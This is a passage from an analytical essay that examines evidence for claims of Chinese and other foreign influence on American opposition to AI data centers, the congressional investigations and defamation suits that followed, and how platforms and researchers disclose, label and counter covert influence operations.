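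Most of the accusations draw on Sam Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, published on May 18, 2026. Lyman describes three channels of foreign influence: state media, a network of nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, and foreign billionaires.

Chinese and Russian state media have openly promoted criticism of American data centers. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN blamed data centers in October 2025 for higher American energy prices, and Russia's RT promoted campaigns to ban them in Maine, New York, South Carolina and Oklahoma. Lyman argues that China's own policy exposes the operation, because Beijing pays up to half the energy costs of its data center operators. This is good evidence of a motive and of hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that the campaigners in Maine had ever heard from RT.

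The most important figure in the report is Singham, an American who sold his technology company and now lives in Shanghai. Lyman cites a Fox News estimate that Singham put about $278 million into six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. One of them, the People's Forum, acknowledged his support in 2021 and called him "a Marxist comrade." According to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairman Smith Reasserts Demands for CCP-Linked Non-Profits to Comply with Committee Oversight* (2026), public reporting indicates that Singham and his wife sent the group more than $20 million through shell companies and donor-advised funds that hid the source.

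CodePink, an antiwar group cofounded by Singham's wife, Jodie Evans, published an article in January 2026 opposing Meta's data centers in Louisiana and Wyoming. A 2023 *New York Times* investigation that Lyman cites found that CodePink got about a quarter of its budget from organizations in the network. It also found that groups in the network shared staff and offices and followed Chinese government positions closely.

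The funding and the sympathy with Beijing are both real, but the evidence doesn't include a payment or an instruction from the Chinese government to Singham, who had his own fortune to give away. Lyman reports that the FBI first investigated Singham in 1974 over ties to radical groups, which suggests that his politics are sincere and long predate his move to Shanghai. Sincere people can still take direction, as the African People's Socialist Party did from Aleksandr Ionov, but prosecutors in that case had messages showing it.

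Lyman's main evidence for a Chinese government source comes from India. In May 2024, the Delhi police filed a chargesheet in a case about NewsClick, an Indian outlet in Singham's network, and called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster." A chargesheet is an accusation that the police still have to prove in court, yet by the end of his report Lyman describes the payments as "judicially identified" as Chinese government money. Three weeks after the report came out, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) presented the allegation to the Justice Department as an established fact about the network, including its American nonprofits, writing that "various investigations have found" China to be its ultimate paymaster. His letter's only two footnotes cite Lyman's report and the *Times* investigation.

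Lyman's evidence of coordinated messaging is also uneven. On March 27, 2026, Tricontinental, a Singham-funded think tank, published a piece about American chip restrictions, and its sister outlet Peoples Dispatch published one about AI in the war on Iran. Lyman calls same-day publication "often the signature of a coordinated messaging operation." But the pieces covered different subjects, and a news outlet that publishes most days will often publish on the same day as another group by chance. The groups' shared staff and offices are much better evidence that they work together, though they don't show that Beijing tells them what to write.

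The foreign billionaires channel has the largest sums and the weakest connection to any state. The figures shrink quickly as they get closer to data centers:

- Six foreign-tied charities gave more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups of all kinds.
- Twelve groups that oppose data centers received more than $39 million from foreign donors, mostly Swiss, British and Danish.
- The Wyss Foundation, which the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss founded, gave $1,255,000 in 2024 to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform. In December 2025, Americans for Financial Reform and more than 230 other organizations signed a letter demanding a national moratorium on new data centers.

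The $39 million is about 2% of the $2 billion, and Lyman doesn't show how much of it paid for work on data centers. He calls the Wyss grant the "cleanest single chain" in the public record, but it went to a group concerned mainly with banks, at least 11 months before the letter. He also finds it telling that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium bill only 107 days after the letter, but coordination between campaigners and sympathetic legislators is ordinary lobbying.

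Lyman offers one link between these donors and China. The Oak Foundation, set up by the British billionaire Alan Parker, has funded environmental work on China's Belt and Road construction program, including through a Beijing group that collaborates with the government. Oak also funds four signatories of the moratorium letter. The Belt and Road work shows that Oak has supported projects Beijing likes. To show that Beijing used Oak to oppose American data centers, an investigator would need evidence that someone in China requested or set conditions on the grants to those four signatories.

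Lyman says that whether the three channels "formally coordinate" is a question for the authorities, but many of the politicians who cited him were less careful.

### From one report to a stack of letters

ICNL's *Investigations of US Nonprofits*, a tracker from a center for nonprofit law, lists most of the official actions that followed.

| Date in 2026 | From | To | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Three House Energy and Commerce Republicans | FBI director and White House science advisers | A briefing on foreign influence campaigns |
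| June 10 | Senator Cotton | Justice Department | A full investigation |
| July 21 | Six House Republicans | Justice Department | An investigation of disclosure and foreign-agent violations |
| July 21 | House Ways and Means Committee | The People's Forum, BreakThrough News, Tricontinental | Subpoenas for records |
| September 10 | House Science Committee | Sierra Club, 350.org and others | Records of foreign funders |
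| September 23 | Chairmen of Ways and Means and the Select Committee on China | Internal Revenue Service | A review of nonprofits' tax-exempt status |
| October 13 | House Ways and Means Committee | The same three Singham-funded groups | A follow-up that appeared to threaten depositions |
| Early December | Representative Pat Fallon | Justice Department | An investigation of a campaign in Maryland |

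Much of this evidence repeats the same sources. The July letter from six members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) cites the Bitcoin Policy Institute in five of its seven footnotes. Another footnote cites a Fox News story that quotes a "former Treasury advisor," which fits Lyman, a former advisor to the Treasury secretary. The Science Committee's letters cite Lyman's report and reports by the American Energy Institute and Americans for Public Trust. Lyman took his $39 million figure from the American Energy Institute and his $2 billion figure from Americans for Public Trust, so the three reports don't corroborate one another on money.

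The June 4 letter also relied on Power the Future, a right-leaning group. Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* quotes the group's claim that foreign adversaries had "engaged in a coordinated effort" to slow American AI. But Portuondo (2026) pointed out in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* that the two reports behind the letter describe funding, similar messages and shared ideology, and don't establish direct coordination between a foreign government and any American campaign.

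Jason Smith, who chairs the Ways and Means Committee, made the strongest claim. "We've tracked down Chinese money," he said in an interview for NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*, and he said it was going to nonprofits that organized protests against data centers. He had singled out the three groups that Singham funds. "Chinese money" could mean money from the Chinese state, a Chinese citizen, or an American who lives in Shanghai, and the public evidence supports only the last of these.

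John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, made a more modest claim at first. In June, the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) repeated OpenAI's finding that the Chinese posts had "no authentic engagement," and Moolenaar said that Americans had legitimate questions about data centers. In September, he and Smith cited the same OpenAI report when they asked the IRS to investigate nonprofits, although the report is not evidence against any American nonprofit.

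The September letter accused the nonprofits of "peddling disinformation campaigns," according to ICNL. Nomani and Mizell (2026) reported on the letter for Fox News in *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*, a headline that implies opposition to the data centers could have existed before any Chinese involvement. Nina Olson of the Center for Taxpayer Rights told NOTUS that the tax authority would probably have to tie the groups to terrorism to revoke their status.

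Fallon, a Texas Republican who had also signed the July letter, made the latest request. Zimmermann (2026), in *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links*, reported on December 3 that Fallon was concerned about a Chinese influence campaign against a $5 billion data center project in Maryland. Chinese-linked accounts did share a Maryland news site's article in January. To connect China with this project's opponents, the Justice Department would need other evidence, such as a payment to an organizer or a message asking someone to testify.

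By early December, no agency, court or committee had publicly found that a foreign state funded or directed an American group's opposition to data centers. The most serious step was a grand jury investigation of Singham, reported in *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* (Crozier, 2026) based on one unnamed source. *DOJ Launches Investigation Into CCP-Aligned Millionaire* (Charles, 2026) described the investigation as covering Singham's funding of left-wing groups and possible financial crimes. An indictment for financial crimes might have nothing to do with data centers.

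The administration has not agreed on this either. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said of the opposition, "It's not organic and local." When a reporter asked President Trump on June 4 whether he was worried that China was funding it, he said, "No, I'm not worried about it."

### Kevin O'Leary's accusation

O'Leary, an investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*, wanted to build the huge data center in Box Elder County, Utah, that most Utah voters opposed. On May 11, 2026, he told Fox's Maria Bartiromo that two Utah organizations, Alliance for a Better Utah and Elevate Strategies, were "cells" and that the Chinese Communist Party was at work. He later told Tucker Carlson that the groups were repurposing the party's content and pushing it onto his social media feed.

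O'Leary's claim seems to have started with comments on his own accounts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Kevin O'Leary sued for defamation after he claimed China fueled opposition*, reports that the accounts had received a flood of hostile comments that he thought bots had written. If he was right, and every one of those bots was in China, that would be evidence that someone was boosting the opposition. It would not connect the bots to two organizations in Utah, let alone show that those organizations were Chinese cells.

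On June 25, O'Leary wrote on Instagram that he had "no evidence" that the two groups, or three people he named, "are funded by China or the Chinese Communist Party." Read literally, the statement withdraws the claim about funding but not the claim that the groups were spreading the party's content. The plaintiffs' law firm said he posted it only after receiving a legal demand. Bartiromo apologized on air the next day.

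In October, Taylor Knuth became the third person named by O'Leary to sue him and Fox News for defamation, after the two organizations and their founders had already sued. Knuth had left Alliance for a Better Utah more than a month before the Bartiromo interview. He says his part in the controversy consisted of a few social media posts and some private conversations, according to KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims*. Fox says it corrected the record on every program where O'Leary had made the claims.

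The defendants want the first suit dismissed. O'Leary argues that no "reasonable viewer" would have taken his statements as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary argues no 'reasonable viewer' took his Chinese influence claims*, *The Salt Lake Tribune*). In June, the same newspaper reported that a Utah senator had apologized for sharing the claim, saying, "I was duped." The accusation apparently persuaded at least one politician, though that doesn't settle what a reasonable viewer would think.

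If the case goes ahead, it could produce better evidence than the congressional letters, because each side can demand the other's records. O'Leary's lawyer said he welcomed the chance to examine the groups' funding. The groups could also ask what information O'Leary had on May 11.

The plaintiffs say the accusation cost them money and led to threats, and Knuth says his job prospects disappeared. It's harder to tell how such accusations affect trust in a whole movement. Opposition to local data centers rose between the spring and August, while the accusations were spreading, but it might have risen faster without them. An experiment could show different people the same story about a residents' group with an accusation of Chinese funding, with the accusation and a retraction, or with neither. Testing the retraction matters because O'Leary's came 45 days after the first interview, and some viewers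 will have seen only the accusation.

False accusations could also harm more than the people accused. An American who wrongly tells voters that China controls their neighbors makes Beijing seem more powerful than it is. Eady and colleagues warned about this kind of effect after Russia's 2016 campaign.

### How much suspicion is reasonable

Still, real foreign direction could look just like what is already visible. Prosecutors could read Ionov's messages, but outsiders can't read those between Singham and the groups he funds.

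There is also evidence of intent. People in China posed as Americans to complain about data centers, and an earlier Chinese network did the same with rare earths projects. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation told the Daily Caller News Foundation that OpenAI's findings made the concerns about foreign influence credible. The findings do make it credible that somebody in China wants to influence the debate, but they include nothing about Singham or the environmental groups.

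In July, the Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed the three groups' communications with Singham and other foreign principals about money and governance, which is at least the right kind of evidence. The groups had refused earlier requests and raised legal objections, according to ICNL. Their refusal is weak evidence of guilt, since a group with nothing to hide may still not want a hostile committee to read its communications.

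The difficulty of detecting hidden direction is not evidence that it exists. The same reasoning would implicate any group with private email, including the Bitcoin Policy Institute. Investigators can instead ask how much of the opposition would remain if the worst suspicions about Singham were true.

Lyman's second report, from June 29, allows a rough estimate of this. It credits the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which he calls the network's political arm, with 21 campaigns in 14 states that delayed, shrank or blocked about $23.6 billion of proposed data centers. Ten of the campaigns ended in local moratoriums. That is almost a fifth of the 54 local moratoriums Lyman had counted in May, but about 2% of the more than 500 that TNW reported by August. The two totals probably use different definitions. By either count, most moratoriums passed without the party's help.

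The party may have made little difference even in the ten towns. An investigator could compare them with similar towns where residents were angry but had no socialist party to join them. If those towns passed moratoriums about as often, the party was mostly joining campaigns that residents would have won anyway.

Masley reached a similar conclusion, although he has no obvious sympathy for the protesters. He calls himself pro-market and blames the backlash partly on a general hostility to building and energy use. He accepts that groups connected with the party may have helped block projects in one or two places, along with "lots of angry locals," but judges the overall foreign effect so far to be "pretty negligible." He also says that in 2011 he could have predicted the anger from his college classmates' politics. The opposition in both Republican and Democratic communities is much better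 evidence that the anger is domestic than this recollection.

Some people who want more data centers think the accusation is bad strategy too. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, wrote that "pretending AI anxiety is fake" was "the surest path to failure."

Many of the accusers, most obviously O'Leary, have a stake in data center construction. Lyman was public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company, where he helped build a one-gigawatt data center in Texas, according to Dossier's *The CCP's War on American AI*. TechNet, a technology industry group, welcomed the June 4 letter and said that it pointed to "compelling evidence." The accused have interests too. Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for moratoriums, dismissed the letter as an attack tied to Big Tech, and would have done so whether or not the letter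 was accurate. These interests are a reason to check the evidence, and anyone can look up the Wyss grant and confirm that it exists.

### Chip controls, AI safety and calls to slow down

Lyman's accusations extend to other arguments about AI. He gives the most detail on export controls, the American rules that limit China's access to advanced chips. Tricontinental has criticized such measures since November 2021. In April 2023, it opened a newsletter by quoting a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson who condemned the controls.

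That is open agreement, with the spokesperson named. The 2021 publication also came out about a year before the United States imposed the chip controls that matter for AI, so it can't have been copied from Beijing's response to them. People can also oppose the controls without being friends of Beijing. Nvidia, the American company that makes the leading AI chips, has argued against them because it wants to sell chips in China.

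The main evidence cited for foreign backing of AI safety advocates is a panel that Sanders held at the Capitol on April 29, 2026, about "the existential threat of AI." Two of the four speakers had Chinese government ties: Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises China's State Council. Xue called the AI race between the two countries "an inaccurate narrative" and argued for cooperation on safety.

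An audience should know about those affiliations, and Lyman is right to point them out. But both men spoke under their own names. Lyman also tries to tie the panel to Chinese state media by saying that Xue had criticized chip controls on CGTN less than three months earlier. The interview was in February 2025, 14 months before the panel, according to the report's own dates. Lyman also writes that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate over AI safety, which would be difficult without talking to people like Xue.

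The moratorium bill shows how easily people confuse helping China with working for it. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, called the bill "China First" because he thought it would give China the lead in AI. He could be right about that even if the Chinese government had nothing to do with the bill, just as China would benefit from badly run American utilities without having any role in running them.

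No public evidence shows a state covertly amplifying American advocates of AI safety, people who want to slow AI development, or American opponents of chip controls. The closest case is the Tech and Tariffs cluster, whose users attacked American technology policy through fake accounts. OpenAI didn't report that those users boosted any safety group.

Influencers on the industry's side could have hidden sponsors too. If a data center developer secretly paid the commentator with 300,000 followers to say that China is behind complaints like Whitt's, this wouldn't be a state influence operation, because no foreign state would be involved. But his audience would be wrong about why he chose the subject, even if he believed what he said. O'Leary's interviews were different, because viewers could know that he was defending his own project.

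Lyman objects to hidden payments when his opponents may have made them. He notes that a House committee is investigating the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a progressive group that Wyss supports, over a reported program of secretly paid influencers. If that program is worth investigating, so is any developer's program of secretly paying influencers.

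## Publishing a finding and acting on it

Politicians have cited OpenAI's report on fake Chinese accounts against American nonprofits that it doesn't mention. An investigator can't prevent this kind of misuse, but a careful disclosure makes it easier to spot. For the forty accounts that boosted Carol Whitt's electricity bill, one might read like this:

> Between February 3 and March 20, forty X accounts posing as Americans reposted 212 posts about household bills by 31 people. X has suspended the accounts. The attached file lists the accounts' creation dates and the time of every repost, and includes three sample posts with their writers' permission. We have high confidence that one operator ran all forty accounts, because they kept sharing the same obscure posts within minutes of each other. We have moderate confidence, based on X's login records, that the operator is in China. We don't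 know who employs the operator, and a firm building accounts to sell could have left the same traces. The reposts brought in about 340 of the most popular post's 12,000 views. We found no contact between the operator and the 31 people. We sell monitoring services to two electricity companies.

The dates let readers compare the activity with polls and news events. Outsiders can use sample posts to find the rest of a network. Darren Linvill, for example, found 90 posts by following a single hashtag in X's screenshots. From the last sentence, readers learn that the publisher's customers might like to see complaints about bills discredited.

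A disclosure can be useful even if it doesn't name a sponsor. In 2022, Meta and Twitter gave the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika data on a network that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. Both companies listed the United States as a country of origin, and Twitter also listed Britain. *U.S. Influence Operations* (DiResta and Perrino, 2022) explains that some of the websites disclosed their US military backing, but that the researchers couldn't firmly connect these sites with the fake personas. So they described the covert accounts without attributing them. *The Washington Post* then reported that their work had prompted a Pentagon review of military information operations.

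It also helps to say which of an operator's own statements are unconfirmed. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an operation that used ChatGPT on correspondence addressed to a US senator. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm that anyone had sent it.

Reach is harder to report well, because the easiest number to publish often doesn't measure it. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, whose Pages had about 184,200 followers. The operators spent around $21,400 on ads. They attracted followers with nonpolitical patriotic ads before posting political material, so the follower count doesn't show how many people saw that material.

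The same report describes amplified speakers well. A Russian campaign promoted Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, while surveying Americans to see whether they viewed him positively. Meta named both publishers and called their articles authentic. Naming Reuters does it little harm, but a search for Whitt's name might bring up the words "Chinese operation" for years, so the investigator should ask her before naming her. X showed the Southern Maryland Chronicle's article in its screenshots, and the publisher then had to deny any connection himself.

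### What Twitter used to release

Between October 2018 and early 2022, Twitter released 37 datasets from operations in 17 countries, with more than 200 million posts, according to X. For accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, it replaced names and other identifying details with codes, in case it had included a genuine or hijacked account by mistake. People who thought they had been wrongly included could appeal. Approved researchers could see the real names if they signed an agreement on how they would use them. This was a sensible answer to the problem that Hamilton 68 handled badly, because it let outsiders check Twitter's work without exposing everyone on the list.

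Twitter decided which accounts to remove, and outsiders then examined what those accounts had done. DiResta says the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 such analyses between 2019 and 2024, which did not always confirm a company's description. Researchers published their analysis of the six networks aimed at the 2022 midterms on November 1, six days after receiving the data.

Twitter handed over that data the day before Elon Musk bought the company. *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law* reported that the company's research consortium later stalled. Most of the detectors discussed earlier were tested on the old releases, including those that Seckin and colleagues used to build their collection, so their scores measure how well they detect operations from before operators had today's AI models.

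Twitter's archive left out deleted posts, so an operator who undid a repost after a few hours could have removed it from the record. Twitter also withheld the login and device data, so outsiders could do little to test its attributions.

Companies now publish much less of the underlying data. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) describes most campaigns in two sentences. In May, for example, Google removed 157 YouTube channels linked to the United States that supported one American party and criticized another. Google didn't name the parties or the channels, so outsiders can't tell whether the channels belonged to invented people or amplified real ones.

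| Publisher | Size of the operation | Material outsiders can check | Attribution | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2018 to 2022 | Every removed account that had posted | Full posts and profiles, except deleted posts | A country or state link, without the technical evidence | Likes and reposts for each post |
| Meta, August 2026 | Accounts, Pages and ad spending | Sample images, and technical indicators on GitHub | A country and sometimes an organization | Follower counts |
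| OpenAI, June 2026 | No count | Screenshots and three hashtags | A probable country or type of employer, with reasons | Little engagement found |
| Google, second quarter of 2026 | Channels and web domains | Nothing | A country for some campaigns | Nothing |

Disclosures also come less often. Meta (2026) lists quarterly threat reports until May 2025, but the next one appeared that December and covered two quarters. Meta removed a Russian network aimed at Hungary before the country's spring 2026 election and described it in the August report. Companies exchange some information privately in the meantime. Google credited a lead from Meta when it blocked two Hungarian-language sites in May.

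### Removing accounts and leaving the post

Once X knows that the forty accounts are fake, it has good reason to suspend them and no reason to act against Whitt's post, which deceives nobody. Facebook's removal of the 2018 protest event shows what real organizers can lose when a company deletes real people's content along with the fake accounts.

Suspension seldom ends an operation. Doppelganger, the Russian network that imitated news sites, went quiet on Meta's platforms in late January 2026. It returned in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary. Meta concluded that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." Operators can also continue on other platforms. DiResta reports that Stanford researchers found 81 China-linked accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them. But replacing accounts costs money, often far more than writing the posts does.

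X could also stop counting the forty accounts' likes and reposts, both in the totals that readers see and in the ranking that decides who sees Whitt's bill. This would remove the false impression of popularity while leaving her real audience alone. It is also a milder response when X is unsure, since a wrongly suspected user keeps their account. But that mildness makes it easy to overuse. The detector in the earlier example flagged 9,998 innocent accounts. If X discounted all of them, each person would lose a little influence over what others see, and none would know to appeal. Discounting therefore makes most sense as a temporary measure while someone reviews the accounts.

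X should also tell Whitt what happened. A private message could explain that fake accounts had shared her bill, that she had done nothing wrong and that her post would stay up. She might then remember the friendly mother from the next county who had messaged her, and save those messages before they disappeared. X's message might also frighten her into silence, so the wording matters. If investigators are still watching the operator, X may have to wait, because Whitt could innocently tell the operator about the warning.

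### Do labels work?

The evidence on labels mostly concerns openly state-owned media. Facebook began labeling state-controlled outlets in June 2020. Engadget's *Facebook’s ‘state-controlled media’ labels appear to reduce engagement* reports that sharing of labeled posts then fell by 34% and likes by 46%. In accompanying experiments, *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* found that labels reduced engagement only if people noticed them and disliked the country named, and that a label naming Canada could increase engagement.

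*The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (2023) examined 49,126 tweets by 30 Chinese media accounts and found that people shared the accounts' tweets less after Twitter introduced labels for state media. But Twitter stopped recommending state media at the same time, which could explain part of the fall.

Twitter's state media labels seem to have done little to change what people believed. Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, showed 2,555 Americans tweets with Twitter's 2022 state media labels, with a fact-check label or with neither. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the accuracy of false tweets at an average of 1.92 without a label, 1.96 with a state media label and 1.73 with a fact-check. Twitter had printed the state media label in small gray text, and only 15% to 31% of those shown one, depending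 on the version, correctly reported which kind of label they had seen.

A fact-check label doesn't suit Whitt's post because the post is accurate, and a more general warning may not stop people from sharing a post. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) found that warnings on false posts reduced trust in the posts more than they reduced people's willingness to share them, and that most kinds of warning had less effect on people who distrusted the media.

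X's location labels are closer to Whitt's case because they concern accounts that may be lying about where they are. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,100 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States but that X placed elsewhere with 4,100 whose locations matched. After X began showing locations, the mismatched accounts posted 13.1% less than they would have had they followed the other accounts' trend. The fall was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% in Asia, but close to zero in Europe, where more of the owners may simply have moved abroad.

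Readers still engaged with each post about as much as they had before X added the location labels, which appear on profile pages, where someone scrolling through posts won't see them. The labels seem to have worked by discouraging the accounts' owners, many of whom were probably not political operators. Before the change, the mismatched accounts had posted more about cryptocurrency and scams than the others, but leaned no further left or right. Chuai and colleagues counted original posts and replies, so their result may not apply to accounts that only repost.

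None of these studies tested a label on a sincere person's post. A notice under Whitt's bill saying that foreign accounts had promoted the post would be accurate, but some readers would conclude that the person who wrote it was foreign or lying. A note beside the repost count, such as "X removed 40 reposts by fake accounts," would make clear that the fake accounts were at fault. An experiment could show people the post with each notice, or with none, and ask whether they believed the writer.

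### Hidden payments

The commentator with 300,000 followers needs a different remedy, because his account is real. Requiring him to disclose who pays him to cover a political subject would inform his listeners without anyone having to judge his opinions. The rule would apply equally to money from a foreign government and from a data center developer. It should probably exempt small sums, so that a student who got a free bus ride to a protest wouldn't have to file a disclosure. The rule would do little if the client lied about its identity, unless the commentator had to make reasonable checks.

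Prosecution suits people who knowingly hid a foreign government's role. An indictment can also reveal unusual detail, as it did about Tenet Media's payments, but its allegations may never be tested in court. Attorney General Pam Bondi's 2025 order narrowing foreign-agent prosecutions makes this remedy less likely in the United States.

### Whether to publicize a failure

If the forty accounts reached almost nobody, an announcement could bring them the audience they never had, as X's announcement probably did for the data center posts. A contractor could also show the headlines to a client as proof that its work mattered. The announcement also gives opponents of a cause something to use against its real supporters. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) predicted in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* that the disclosure would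 fuel Republican and pro-AI claims of foreign meddling, which it did.

Failed operations are still worth reporting. Publishing lets other companies and researchers search for the same operators, as Linvill did. It also lets outsiders examine the company's own decisions, including any mistaken suspensions. If companies reported only the operations that succeeded, the public would think that foreign campaigns usually work. OpenAI also argued that failed posts still show which arguments foreign operators are trying out.

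These arguments favor routine publication over a dramatic announcement. A company can send the technical details to other platforms at once and include the case in its next regular report, stating the operation's reach in the first sentence. It doesn't need to reprint the cartoons. An immediate public warning makes sense when people have to act on it, for instance if fake accounts are sending voters to the wrong polling place.

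DiResta found it remarkable that X's announcement came nearly three months after OpenAI's report. X had already suspended the accounts that Linvill found, so the delay was partly in telling the public. Earlier disclosure could still have helped others look for the same operators on their own platforms.

### Who can still do the work

The Stanford Internet Observatory has closed. DiResta blames political pressure from people who denied the result of the 2020 election. Several US government offices closed or shrank at around the same time:

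- **State Department:** The Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, became a smaller-profile office with a new name in December 2024. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office in April 2025, as described in Kyiv Independent's *US shuts down office combating Russian disinformation, Rubio says*.
- **FBI:** Bondi disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, Michigan Public (2025) reported. It had shared information with state officials and social media companies.
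- **CISA:** The agency put staff who worked on foreign disinformation on leave. According to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025), the administration also cut $10 million from two cybersecurity programs, one of which helped election officials.
- **Office of the Director of National Intelligence:** It scaled back its Foreign Malign Influence Center and gave many of the center's duties to other offices, according to the Brennan Center. Just Security notes that by law the center can't formally close until 2028.

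The government may be rebuilding some of this capacity. DiResta points to a State Department contractor's 2026 advertisement for researchers who could analyze foreign propaganda and map networks of fake accounts.

For now, much of the expertise is inside companies. OpenAI's investigators include Ben Nimmo, who came from DFRLab, Graphika and Meta, and Albert Zhang, who came from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (OpenAI, 2026). They know the field well, but they work for a company that needs data centers. Clemson's researchers and commercial firms such as Graphika and Alethea still publish, but without the regular supply of data that Twitter once provided.

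In Europe, the French government agency VIGINUM and the European Union's diplomatic service still publish reports on foreign operations. Independent groups contribute too. GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, was the first to expose an invented research institute that a Russian campaign used to disguise its surveys in Moldova.

The EU's Digital Services Act also gives approved researchers a legal way to get platform data, which *Accountable Social Platforms* presents as an opportunity to make up for the access Twitter's new owner withdrew. However, the law only covers research on risks within the EU. A European university could use it to study Russian ads in Hungary, but would struggle to justify a request about an electricity bill in Ohio.

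### The censorship dispute

Critics of this work make a serious argument. The US government may not order a website to delete lawful opinions, but it can get them deleted by less visible means. An official sends a company a list of suspicious posts, or passes it to a university group that the company trusts. The company, which has mergers and regulation to consider, removes the posts. The people who wrote them never learn who complained, and no judge reviews the decision. "Foreign influence" is an especially convenient reason because the accusation can rest on secret evidence and, as Hamilton 68 showed, can easily be made against Americans who happen to share a foreign government's views. Americans also have a right to read foreign propaganda. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on receiving it by mail.

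This argument gets stronger when the speakers are sincere, because Americans like Whitt produced most of the material that an official might flag. Rubio said the State Department's center had "actively silenced and censored the voices of Americans." Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025).

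The main court case concerned domestic speech, much of it about COVID-19. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals accused federal agencies of coercing social media companies. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it never decided whether the agencies had broken the law. Three dissenting justices thought the agencies probably had. The Louisiana Attorney General quotes the dissenters' description of "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign."

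The case ended with a settlement in March 2026. As the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* explains, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA may not threaten to punish companies for leaving protected speech up. They may still give companies information, which the companies can use as they wish, and officials may say publicly that a post is wrong.

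DiResta replies that the work under attack was itself speech. Platforms removed accounts under their own rules, and her team then told the public what those accounts had done. The team applied the same scrutiny to contractors linked to the Pentagon. When the Justice Department (2026) settled a similar lawsuit in May, one of its officials said that the proper antidote to disliked speech "is more speech." A published analysis of a fake network is an example.

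DiResta also disputes the account of 2020, when she helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group that monitored false claims about voting. The State Department's center sent the group 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The group thought nine were worth passing to a platform. None of the 15 included a request to remove anything, and the platforms ignored some of what the group sent them. DiResta is defending her own work, but a Republican committee chairman has made the documents public.

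Her reply is convincing about analyzing accounts that a platform has already removed, but weaker about tips. An official who sends a company a link to a post doesn't have to ask for its removal, because both sides know that removal is a likely result. Fifteen tips are also a small part of the contact between the government and the platforms, so they can't show that every other agency behaved as well.

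Governments could answer much of the objection by changing what they send to platforms. A tip about Whitt's case should list the forty accounts and the evidence that one operator runs them, and leave out her post and her opinion of the utility. The agency could log its tips and publish the log after a fixed delay. The platform could tell every suspended user that a government tip had played a part, so that an innocent person among the forty would know what to appeal against.
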